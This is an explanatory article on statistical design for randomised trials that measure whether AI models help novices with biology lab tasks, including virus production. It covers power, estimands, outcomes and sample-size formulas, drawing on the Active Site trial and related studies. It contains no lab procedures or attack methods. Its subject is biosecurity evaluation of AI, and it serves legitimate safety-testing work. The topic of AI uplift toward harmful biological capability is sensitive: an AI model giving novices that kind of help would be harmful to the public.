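# Sample allocation and statistical power in randomised uplift trials of AI models

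## What an uplift trial compares, and the statistical terms it needs

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or an alternative, usually ordinary internet search. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare the results. Each group is called an arm. The group with the model is the AI arm, and the group without it is the control arm. Much of the interest comes from biosecurity, where governments and AI developers want to know whether a chatbot could help a novice, someone with little or no laboratory training, do work that used to require an expert. Other researchers run such trials on programmers, law students and office workers. A trial with too few people can miss a large effect, so its size and layout matter.

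Uplift is the change in people's performance that access to an AI model causes, compared with a stated alternative. It can be zero or negative. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, AI tools from early 2025 increased the time experienced open-source programmers took to complete tasks by 19%.

A definition of uplift has to include the alternative that the model is compared with, because the measured uplift depends on it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, every participant used a model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure can't be compared with one from a trial whose controls had only a search engine.

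*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for these experiments, lists several competing meanings of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, use the word for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help with real-world harm. OpenAI, when it uses the word, means the improvement of one model version over another. The neutral sense is the safest for an experiment meant to find out whether there is any improvement.

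### Why a model's own test scores are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to the model alone, and it is much quicker to run than an uplift trial. By early 2025, models did very well on biological benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Luca Righetti recounts in a post for METR. If scores like that carried over to the people using the model, a novice with o3 should have done well in the laboratory that summer.

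*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, named after the organisation that ran it. In the trial, 153 novices worked for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks. Both arms could use the internet, and the AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants in the AI arm did, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm.

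The participants probably account for some of the gap between exam and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in expert vocabulary, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model. The models also account for some of the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice and did much worse when prompts were poor. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the result may not apply to them.

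A standard discount on the benchmark score won't work either, because the gap between models alone and novices using them varies from test to test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions at a computer, with or without models. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 0.605 and novices using models scored only 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211. The models clearly helped novices on the Virology Capabilities Test, where they scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 with only the internet.

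Righetti describes a trial as measuring a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it. That combination is closer to what decision-makers care about, but he warns that a trial can understate how much the same model will help people once they have had months of practice or better tools. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous output from a model, also involves people, but *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that it often lacks the controlled structure that a causal estimate needs. Without a control arm, researchers can't tell how the testers would have done with a search engine instead.

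### Who uses the results

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, several of which concern help to non-experts. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) try to make such thresholds measurable in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a paper from Amazon and a consultancy. They count a gain as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Their study compared people who had the model with people who had only public tools. A further group worked first without the model and then with it, which let the researchers separate help in making a plan from help in revising one. The findings informed decisions about mitigation and deployment.

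Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials also contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They describe previous uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

Timing limits how much a large trial can inform any single release. Righetti writes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned launch, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. He proposes perhaps two substantial trials a year, to check whether the quicker benchmarks can still be trusted and whether safeguards on models already in use need tightening. That works only if a developer can still change the safeguards after release. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent ones probably took months to build.

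The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. These laws cover evaluation in general, and an uplift trial is one kind of evaluation.

### The comparison nobody can make directly

A novice would get some result, Y(1), if she had the model and some result, Y(0), if she had only the alternative. Each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. These are her two potential outcomes, and the effect of the model on her is Y(1) − Y(0). No experiment can observe this effect, because once she has done the task one way she is no longer a novice at it. Zhang and colleagues had ten of their participants alternate between the two conditions from task to task, which deals with differences in ability between people, but each person still attempted any given question under only one condition.

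Averages are recoverable, because the average of the individual effects equals a difference between two averages:

average effect = average of Y(1) over all participants − average of Y(0) over all participants

If researchers assign participants to the arms at random, the AI arm is a random sample of everyone in the trial, and its success rate estimates what the whole group would have achieved with the model. The control arm's success rate estimates what the whole group would have achieved without it. If participants chose their own arm, the more able ones might pick the model, and the researchers would then mistake the effect of their ability for an effect of the model.

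Random assignment does not determine who takes part in a trial. In an update on its work with programmers, METR (2026) reported that it was probably missing data on the most active adopters of AI, mainly because developers had come to expect more from the tools, and partly because pay was lower in the second study. The average effect is therefore an average over the participants, who may not be the people of most interest.

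The notation also relies on two assumptions. The first is that nobody else's assignment affects the novice's result, since Y(1) and Y(0) have only her own assignment in the brackets. If she is in the control arm and a friend in the AI arm passes on the model's advice, her result is no longer Y(0). The second is that everyone in the AI arm receives the same treatment, since the single label "1" covers them all. If the provider updates the model halfway through the trial, early and late participants receive different treatments. Statisticians call these together the stable unit treatment value assumption. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described problems with both.

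### An invented trial with twenty novices

Suppose that twenty novices join a trial and that, unlike in a real trial, we know both potential outcomes for each of them. Five would succeed with or without the model, seven would succeed only with it, one would succeed only without it because of the model's misleading answers, and seven would fail either way. So 12 of the 20 (60%) would succeed with the model and 6 (30%) without it.

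The 30% is the base rate, the share of people who succeed under the control condition. The risk difference is the AI arm's success rate minus the control arm's, here 30 percentage points. The risk ratio is the one divided by the other, here 2. ("Risk" is a habit from medicine, where the outcome was usually death or disease.)

Now the researchers draw ten of the twenty people for the AI arm, which they can do in 184,756 ways. In about 8% of these draws the AI arm does no better than the control arm, and in another 8% it has at least six more successes, which is at least double the true effect. The people and the model are the same in every draw, so all the variation is due to chance.

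Suppose the draw happens to come out right, with six successes in the AI arm and three in the control arm. The researchers see only those counts and need to assess whether the model made a difference. If it made none, the same nine people would have succeeded in either arm, and randomly reassigning the twenty participants would produce a gap of three or more successes, in either direction, 37% of the time. This figure is the P value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model makes no difference. Counting only gaps in the model's favour gives a one-sided P value, here 18%.

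Before the trial, researchers fix how small the P value must be for them to declare uplift. This cut-off is the significance level, or alpha, and it is the chance they accept of declaring uplift when there is none. Alpha is usually 5%, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for novel claims. Even at 5%, in a test that counts gaps in both directions, the AI arm would need nine successes out of ten if the control arm had three.

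The standard error puts a size on the chance variation. It is roughly how far the estimate would typically land from the truth if the researchers repeated the trial with fresh novices. For two success rates of 0.6 and 0.3, with ten people behind each, it is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 10) = 0.21

or 21 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from −12 to +72 points. If researchers computed such intervals in trial after trial, about 95% of them would contain the true effect (with arms this small the approximation is rough). The observed counts are compatible with a model that does mild harm and with one that turns most novices into successes.

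The researchers are wrong to stop at reporting no significant uplift, because the model doubled the success rate. Their result is a false negative. A trial's power is its chance of avoiding this error when uplift of a stated size exists. With twenty new people, ten in each group, and true success rates of 60% and 30%, the power is about 12% using Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) at the two-sided 5% level. About seven in eight such trials would therefore miss the effect. The main remedy is to recruit more people. How many more depends on the base rate and the size of effect that matters.

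In the Active Site trial, the base rate for the three core tasks was 6.6%, the risk difference was −1.4 points, and the risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with a model that cuts success by about three quarters and with one that multiplies it by about two and a half, so "no significant difference" should not be read as "no difference". Zhang and colleagues state that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the risk ratio is nearer 3.4.

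Excluding people who quit can bias the comparison. Suppose two of the four who failed in the invented AI arm had quit on the first day. Excluding them would raise the arm's success rate from 6 in 10 to 6 in 8, even though the model has not improved. People often quit because the work is going badly, and the model may affect how well it goes, so those who stay are no longer a random sample. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing everyone according to the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards.

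Hong and colleagues took that approach in their main analysis and counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. For cell culture alone, the success rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. Among the 128 participants who stayed and attended enough sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value was 0.025. Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, but only the first comparison has the full protection against bias that random assignment provides.

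### How large these trials usually are

The best picture of normal practice comes from the interview study by Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 people experienced in running uplift studies of language models, and 16 agreed to talk. Together the interviewees discussed 16 distinct studies, six on biology or biological risk and the rest on subjects such as software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. All but one of the studies were randomised trials with at least two arms. Seven of the 16 aimed, at least in part, to assess worst-case misuse.

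The smallest of the 16 studies had fewer than 20 participants and the largest had nearly 5,000. The median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. The interviewers found their experts partly by asking experts to suggest others, and only one expert worked at an AI company, so the figures probably miss much of what developers do in private. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

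A trial of the median size, split evenly, has 55 people in each arm. At success rates of 60% and 30%, its standard error would be 9 points instead of 21, and the confidence interval around the 30-point difference would run from about 12 to 48 points. That interval would exclude zero but include both modest and very large benefits.

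## Choosing the outcome and the effect size the trial must detect

A confidence interval from 12 to 48 points is narrow enough for a developer that would tighten its safeguards for any uplift above 10 points, but too wide for one that would do so only above 30. So the researchers have to decide what outcome to measure, and how large an effect matters, before they work out how many people to recruit.

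### Writing down the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a trial aims to estimate. Hong and colleagues framed theirs with ICH E9(R1), a guideline for clinical drug trials. Anyone following it has to state whose performance is being studied, which two conditions the trial compares, what the outcome is, which summary compares the arms (such as a difference or a ratio), and what happens to the data when a participant quits or breaks the rules.

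The main estimand of the Active Site trial concerns adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. It is roughly the share who would complete all three core tasks in eight weeks if assigned the internet plus the models, minus the share who would do so if assigned the internet alone. The analysis is by intention to treat.

The guideline calls that last instruction a treatment-policy strategy. It estimates the effect of offering access to a group in which some people will lose interest. For time to completion, Hong and colleagues instead used a hypothetical strategy. They counted a participant's time only until she left and estimated how long she would have taken had she stayed. This assumes that participants who left would have progressed at the same rate as everyone else, which is doubtful if people leave because the work is going badly.

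The choice of population matters just as much. The person of concern in a safety test may have used AI models for months. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that most of the practitioners interviewed wanted participants in such tests to have some AI training or already know the tools. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training before randomisation. A trial of practised users would estimate a different quantity, so its result could differ from Active Site's without either trial being wrong.

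Task details can also change what a trial measures. In one virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the system. They acknowledge that the trial therefore tested how well participants could interpret a paper with or without a model, more than how well they could search the literature from scratch, and that this probably reduced the measured uplift.

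### Closeness to the threat against information

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose the outcome by first stating explicitly who might misuse the model and for what. If the concern is an untrained person acting alone, it may be enough to record whether participants succeed within a set time. If the danger depends on producing some minimum quantity, they would measure the yield of a harmless substitute.

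Their own pilot shows how much the measured uplift can depend on the definition of success. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished, a difference of 40 percentage points. After a second attempt, the counts were four and three, a difference of 20 points. With so few people in each arm, either difference could easily be due to chance, but changing only the definition, from success on the first attempt to success within two, halved the apparent uplift.

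Active Site explains in its summary of the trial that it chose end-to-end success, meaning completion of all three core tasks, because a person who fails any one of them would fail to construct a virus. This outcome still doesn't fully measure whether participants could construct one, since they did the tasks separately in an equipped laboratory and never had to join them into one project, but it comes closer than success on any single task.

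Few people succeed at every task, so a handful of lucky participants can swing a trial that measures end-to-end success. This outcome is poor at detecting help confined to part of the work, though it can do as well as a single-task outcome when the model helps with every task. Suppose that each of three tasks has a 40% success rate without the model and that success on one is independent of success on the others. End-to-end success is then 0.4³, or 6.4%. If the model raises all three rates to 50%, end-to-end success rises to 12.5%, and a trial needs about 358 people per arm to detect the change (80% power, two-sided 5% test). Detecting the rise from 40% to 50% on a single task takes about 385. But if the model raises the rate on only one task, end-to-end success rises to just 8%, and detecting that takes about 4,100 people per arm.

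Even a large gain on one task adds very little to the number of people who can complete the whole process if the other tasks still stop almost everyone. In that case, a small change in the completion rate correctly reflects how little the help matters overall.

The Active Site trial recorded several outcomes for each task. The milestones in the table are partial results that the team registered before the trial.

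| Task | Completed, AI arm | Completed, control arm | Milestone, AI arm | Milestone, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 18.2% | 9.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level in the full group of 153. For virus production, more people in the AI arm completed the task than reached its milestone, because the milestone used a different laboratory measurement, which turned out to be harder to pass. A partial outcome has to be a step towards the final one, and researchers should use a pilot to check that it is.

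Time to completion can reveal an effect that a yes-or-no outcome misses. In cell culture, Hong and colleagues averaged the time each participant went without succeeding, up to a cut-off of about 53 days. The average was 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 in the control arm, a difference of six days (95% confidence interval one to eleven). For the three core tasks together, the difference was 0.1 days because hardly anyone finished, so nearly everyone had the same value. Time works well when most people eventually succeed, but it is harder to interpret when participants have several tasks open at once, as these did, because someone may finish cell culture sooner by putting off the cloning.

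Scores carry even more information. Zhang and colleagues scored the accuracy of 57 participants across many questions and found an odds ratio of 4.16. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, well above the value of 1 that would indicate no effect. But these scores measure laboratory performance less directly, because a novice can know the right answer and still fail to keep the cells alive.

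Researchers who choose among so many outcomes after seeing the data will usually find one that appears to show an effect. If a model had no effect on any of four independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test is 19%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends one primary outcome, or one composite with weights justified beforehand, and warns against trying new metrics once the planned ones have shown nothing. Changes are sometimes unavoidable. After its trial, Active Site cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value because participants had received too little material to meet it. No one analysing the data yet knew who was in which arm, so the change could not have deliberately favoured one.

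### Using the steps in between

A yes-or-no outcome gives the same zero to a participant who never started and to one who failed at the last step. If the steps come in a fixed order, researchers can record the furthest one each person reached and analyse that instead. The usual tool is a proportional-odds model. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the model assumes that

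odds of reaching step k or beyond in the AI arm = θ × odds of reaching step k or beyond in the control arm

with the same θ at every step. A θ above 1 means that people with the model tend to get further.

Suppose that 80% of controls start a task, 50% get halfway and 10% finish. Their odds of reaching these three points are 4, 1 and 0.11. If θ is 2, the odds in the AI arm are 8, 2 and 0.22, so 89% start, 67% get halfway and 18% finish. All three comparisons contribute to the estimate of θ, whereas an analysis of completion uses only the last.

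Recording how far each participant got, instead of only whether they finished, can greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs. The precision each participant contributes is roughly proportional to 1 − Σp³, where p is the share of all participants with a given result and the sum runs over all possible results. This comes to 0.89 for the four results here (never started, started, halfway, finished) and 0.36 if researchers record only whether people finished. At 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, the trial needs about 111 people per arm with four results and about 270 with two.

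In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to each of the four tasks that followed the micropipetting warm-up. They divided the tasks into 22 steps, from a participant's own report of having started, through requesting the right materials, to full success. The share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI arm for every step except the final one in molecular cloning. The Bayesian models combined the data with a weak starting assumption to give a probability that θ is above 1, which ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. However, end-to-end success was no higher in the AI arm.

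The tally of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are far from independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has reached the first four, so an arm that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps. Treating the steps as independent coin tosses would wrongly put the chance of doing so well at about 1 in 180,000. The posterior probabilities are a much better guide. With weak starting assumptions, 96% corresponds roughly to a one-sided P value of 0.04 and 81% to one of 0.19. The tally also depends on which steps are counted, and Active Site reports it as 16 out of 17 in its own summary.

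### Are the steps evidence of risk?

Hong and colleagues argue that someone who reaches a later step may be more likely to succeed eventually. Their participants had 39 four-hour sessions, and a determined person outside the laboratory could take longer. On this view, the low completion rates partly reflect the time limit, and measuring steps shows help that would have led to completion with more time. Also, if trials can detect uplift only once novices are completing every step, the warning will come late.

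But progress matters only if it gets people past the obstacle that stops them. In molecular cloning, the AI arm requested its first materials sooner but requested the *correct* materials at a similar rate, and the participants' transcripts contained many wrong sequences and reagents. More of the AI arm than of the other arm reached the milestone, but fewer finished. A proportional-odds model handles this pattern poorly because it assumes the same θ for every step. It averages a benefit at the start with a possible deficit at the end, so the estimate can suggest that AI helped people finish even though no such benefit was observed.

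The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the steps. The two arms did almost equally well on the registered milestone for virus production, which required a score of 25% on an intermediate measurement. The later list of steps used a cut-off of 5% instead, and the AI arm was ahead at that cut-off. The earliest step relies on participants' own reports, and participants knew which arm they were in.

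The step analysis is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 helped novices get started, but weak evidence that they brought more novices close to producing a virus. A future trial could strengthen this evidence by registering the steps in advance, leaving out self-reports, and checking whether θ is similar at the early and late steps. It could also split the work into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, so that everyone faces the hard parts. In the Active Site trial, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so the participants who reached that stage in each arm were no longer random samples.

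Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that studies should aim for a rich description of what happened at each point. Description is the better way to learn *how* a model helps. But variation between people doesn't justify giving up on statistical power, because random assignment spreads it across the arms and the standard error accounts for it. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how often the method gives the wrong answer.

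### Detecting uplift and ruling it out

A trial can aim to detect uplift or to rule out uplift above some margin. Treating every non-significant result as reassurance would reward developers for running very small trials, which often miss real uplift. A very small trial is unlikely to rule out uplift above the margin, because its confidence interval is too wide.

Both aims require someone to say how much uplift matters. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the trial would detect with the chosen power, and it should equal the smallest uplift that would change a decision. Without earlier results, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 50%, that means 15 to 20 percentage points. With a base rate of 6.6%, it means 7 to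 10 points, which would more than double the number of people who succeed. A default like this can't replace an argument about consequences. If 1,000 novices made a serious attempt, 5 points of uplift would mean 50 more successes, and whether that is tolerable depends on the task.

Luca Righetti, in his METR post, uses 15 points as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find, and suggests that developers think beforehand about which results would trigger new safeguards. How many people would it take to rule out 15 points? Let p be the base rate and n the number of people in each arm, and suppose that the model in fact has no effect. The standard error of the risk difference is then

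SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Researchers can exclude the margin if the upper confidence limit, which is the estimate plus z_alpha × SE, lies below it. Here z_alpha is the number of standard errors that goes with the chosen significance level, 1.645 for a one-sided 5%. The estimate itself varies around zero from trial to trial. For 90% power, the limit must stay below the margin even when the estimate comes out 1.282 standard errors too high, and that number is z_beta. So the margin has to be at least (z_alpha + z_beta) × SE, and solving for n gives

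n per arm = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

With the 6.6% base rate from the Active Site trial, ruling out a 15-point effect takes about 47 people per arm, 10 points about 106, and 5 points about 423. A margin one third as wide needs nine times as many people. If the base rate were 30%, ruling out 15 points would take 160 people per arm. With 47 people per arm and a 6.6% base rate, each arm would have only about three successes, too few to trust the normal approximation behind the formula, so a team planning a trial this small should check the sample size by simulation.

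Assuming no true effect can also understate the sample a trial needs. If the model really adds 3 points, a trial that must show the uplift is below 5 has a gap of only 2 points to detect instead of 5, so it needs nearly 3,200 people per arm rather than 423. With a margin of 15 points, the number per arm rises from 47 to 89. A narrow margin is therefore risky if the model probably helps a little.

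Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −9.9 to +6.9 points for the risk difference in end-to-end success. Their trial therefore ruled out an uplift of 15 points on that outcome, for those participants and those models, but could not rule out an uplift of 5 points. For cell culture, the interval is −1.8 to +28.1 points, so an uplift of 15 points remains quite possible. A claim that a trial has ruled out material uplift must therefore state both the outcome and the margin.

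### How strict the test should be

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test with an alpha of 0.05 because they expected that models would help, if they had any effect. At 80% power, such a test needs about a fifth fewer people than a two-sided one, but it cannot show that a model made people perform worse. That may be acceptable in a misuse trial, since a developer would probably make the same decision after finding worse performance as after finding no uplift. It would be a mistake in a productivity trial, because models can slow people down, as METR found with programmers. In either case, researchers have to choose the direction in advance, because choosing it after seeing which arm was ahead would raise the false-positive rate to 10%.

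*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* justifies its alpha of 0.005 for novel claims by arguing that early studies set precedents for a young field, that researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and that people will base important deployment decisions on the results. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The framework is only a proposal, since nobody has tested whether studies that follow it are better.

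With two-sided tests and 80% power, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 takes about 70% more participants. The lower threshold takes more than twice as many as the one-sided 0.05 used in the Active Site trial. Without the extra participants, a trial with 80% power at a two-sided 0.05 has only 50% power at 0.005.

The opposing argument is that a missed danger may cost more than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to safeguards that a model didn't need, which may block legitimate scientists until someone loosens them. A missed danger could end in an attack. The expected cost of a testing rule is

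P(uplift) × chance of missing it × cost of a miss + P(no uplift) × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm

In the trial just described, the stricter threshold of 0.005 raises the chance of a miss from 20% to 50%. It lowers the chance of wrongly declaring uplift from 2.5% to 0.25%, because only half of a two-sided alpha lies on that side. If uplift was as likely as not before the trial, the stricter threshold is better only when a false alarm is more than about 13 times as harmful as a miss, which seems implausible for biological weapons. If the prior chance of uplift was only 10%, a false alarm would still have to be about 1.5 times as harmful, so the case for 0.005 in a safety trial of fixed size looks weak. The case is much stronger when testing claims that an AI product makes workers more productive, because a false positive can mislead a whole industry and a miss does little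 harm.

In a trial designed to rule out uplift, alpha is the chance of declaring a model acceptable when its uplift is really as large as the margin. This is the dangerous error, and in a trial designed to detect uplift its probability is beta. A stricter alpha makes the error less likely but requires more participants. With a 6.6% base rate and 90% power, lowering the one-sided alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of people needed per arm from about 47 to 82 to exclude an uplift of 15 points, and from about 423 to 734 to exclude 5 points.

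## Calculating the sample size for two arms

To detect uplift, a trial needs an estimate far enough above zero to be statistically significant. The required sample size depends on the standard error, as it does when ruling uplift out. The derivation starts with outcomes measured on a scale, such as test scores, because the calculation is simplest for them, and then moves to success rates.

### A difference in means

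Suppose that scores within each arm have a standard deviation of σ and that each arm has n people. The average of n scores then has a variance of σ²/n. The variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n)

Researchers declare uplift if the estimated difference exceeds z_alpha × SE. If the model really adds δ points, the estimates from repeated trials centre on δ, and 90% of them lie above δ − 1.282 × SE. The trial therefore has 90% power when that point falls exactly on the cut-off:

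δ − z_beta × SE = z_alpha × SE

Putting in the standard error and solving for n gives

n per arm = 2σ²(z_alpha + z_beta)² / δ²

Here z_alpha is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5% and 1.960 for a two-sided one, z_beta is 1.282 for 90% power and 0.842 for 80%, and δ is the minimum detectable effect. Researchers usually estimate the standard deviation, σ, from a pilot or an earlier study. They should treat this estimate with some caution, because a standard deviation 20% larger than expected raises the required sample size by 44%.

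The sample size depends on δ and σ only through their ratio. With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the formula reduces to 17.1 divided by the square of that ratio, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. An effect of half a standard deviation requires 69 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a default effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires between 108 and 191 people per arm.

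The formula treats σ as known, whereas a real analysis estimates it from the data and uses a t-test, which requires a larger sample. The difference is small unless the arms are tiny. In *Statistical primer*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) plan an imaginary trial of watermelon extract for high blood pressure, with an expected drop of 7 units and a standard deviation of 10. The formula gives 33 people per arm (80% power, two-sided 5% test), and more accurate software gives 34.

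### Two success rates

With a yes-or-no outcome, researchers don't have to guess σ separately. Someone who succeeds with probability p has an outcome with variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. But they do have to guess the base rate, and if the model changes the success rate it changes the variance too. The calculation therefore needs two standard errors. Let p_C be the success rate in the control arm, p_A the rate in the AI arm, and p̄ the average of the two. Then

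SE if the model makes no difference = √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

SE if the rates are p_C and p_A = √((p_C(1 − p_C) + p_A(1 − p_A)) / n)

The cut-off for declaring uplift depends on the first, because the test asks what would happen if both arms shared one success rate. The scatter of the estimates around the true effect depends on the second. Setting the gap p_A − p_C equal to z_alpha times the first plus z_beta times the second, and solving for n, gives

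n per arm = [z_alpha√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_beta√(p_C(1 − p_C) + p_A(1 − p_A))]² / (p_A − p_C)²

This is the sample size for a pooled z-test, which combines both arms to estimate the shared rate. An unpooled test uses the second standard error throughout, and *A new approach for sizing trials with composite binary endpoints* (2018) gives both variances. The choice makes little difference. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the pooled formula gives 89 people per arm and the unpooled one 86.

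Unless stated otherwise, the examples with success rates from here on use a one-sided alpha of 0.05, 90% power, the pooled z-test and arms of equal size. Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial with the same settings. A two-sided 5% test with 80% power would need about 8% fewer people.

If a model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the average rate is 15%, the first square root is 0.505 and the second is 0.500. The bracket is then 1.645 × 0.505 + 1.282 × 0.500 = 1.472. Squaring this gives 2.167, and dividing by 0.1² gives 216.7, so each arm needs 217 people.

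### The design of the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial used this formula correctly and still ended up with far too few people for its main outcome.

The laboratory work ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The control arm had 76 people and the AI arm had 77. The team recruited them from around Boston, and 81% were undergraduates.

The organisers made the work deliberately hard. Hong and colleagues report that each task came with a goal but no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and order them from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and received only safety training and an introduction to AI models, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Firewalls blocked the control arm from using AI tools. The AI arm used models without safety classifiers, the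 filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so refusals by those filters could not explain a lack of uplift.

The staff who judged the samples received them mixed together and did not know which arm each one came from. The team registered end-to-end success as the primary outcome before participants began.

### How the plan arrived at 75 people per arm

The formula requires an end-to-end success rate for each arm, which Hong and colleagues calculated from assumed success rates for the three tasks. The table compares these assumed rates with the observed ones.

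| Task | Planned, control | Planned, AI | Observed, control | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If success on each task were independent of success on the others, the end-to-end rate would be the product of the three rates, or 13.0% in the control arm. The team instead assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, since someone who is good at keeping cells alive has a better chance of getting them to produce a virus. For two yes-or-no outcomes with success rates a and b and correlation ρ, the chance of succeeding at both is

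P(both) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In the control arm this is 0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.246, or 0.321. Multiplying by the 58.5% for cloning gives 18.8%, which matches the published figure.

The same calculation for the AI arm gives 0.58 × 0.63 + 0.40 × 0.238, or 0.461. Multiplying this by 85.5% gives 39.4%, one percentage point below the published 40.4%. A cell-culture rate of 60% instead of 58% would produce 40.4%, so one of the printed figures may be a mistake. The discrepancy matters little, because detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% requires 75 people per arm, as the team reported, and detecting a rise to 39.4% requires 82. The team aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropout and enrolled 153, which would still have given about 88% power with the lower figure.

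The assumed correlation also has little effect on the sample size. Without it, the planned rates would be 13.0% and 31.2%, and the trial would need 88 people per arm.

The plan failed because of the success rates it assumed for each task. Hong and colleagues write that the work proved harder for novices than experts and pilot tests had suggested. They also say that controls did much better at cell culture than anticipated, although the planning figure of 53% was close to the observed 55.3%. The biggest error was in cloning, where the plan assumed a 58.5% success rate for controls and the observed rate was 18.4%. Correcting that figure alone cuts the planned end-to-end rate for controls from 18.8% to 5.9%. The plan also assumed that the models would help most with cloning, by 27 percentage points, and least with cell culture, by five. In the trial, the AI arm did about 14 points better than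 controls in cell culture and about three points worse in cloning.

With all three observed control rates, the planning calculation gives an end-to-end success rate of 2.4%, or about two people out of 76, but five succeeded. The same people tended to do well at both cloning and virus production, which the plan had treated as unrelated, and this partly offset the low success rates on individual tasks.

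The comparison of end-to-end success gave a one-sided P value of 0.759. So few participants succeeded that two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

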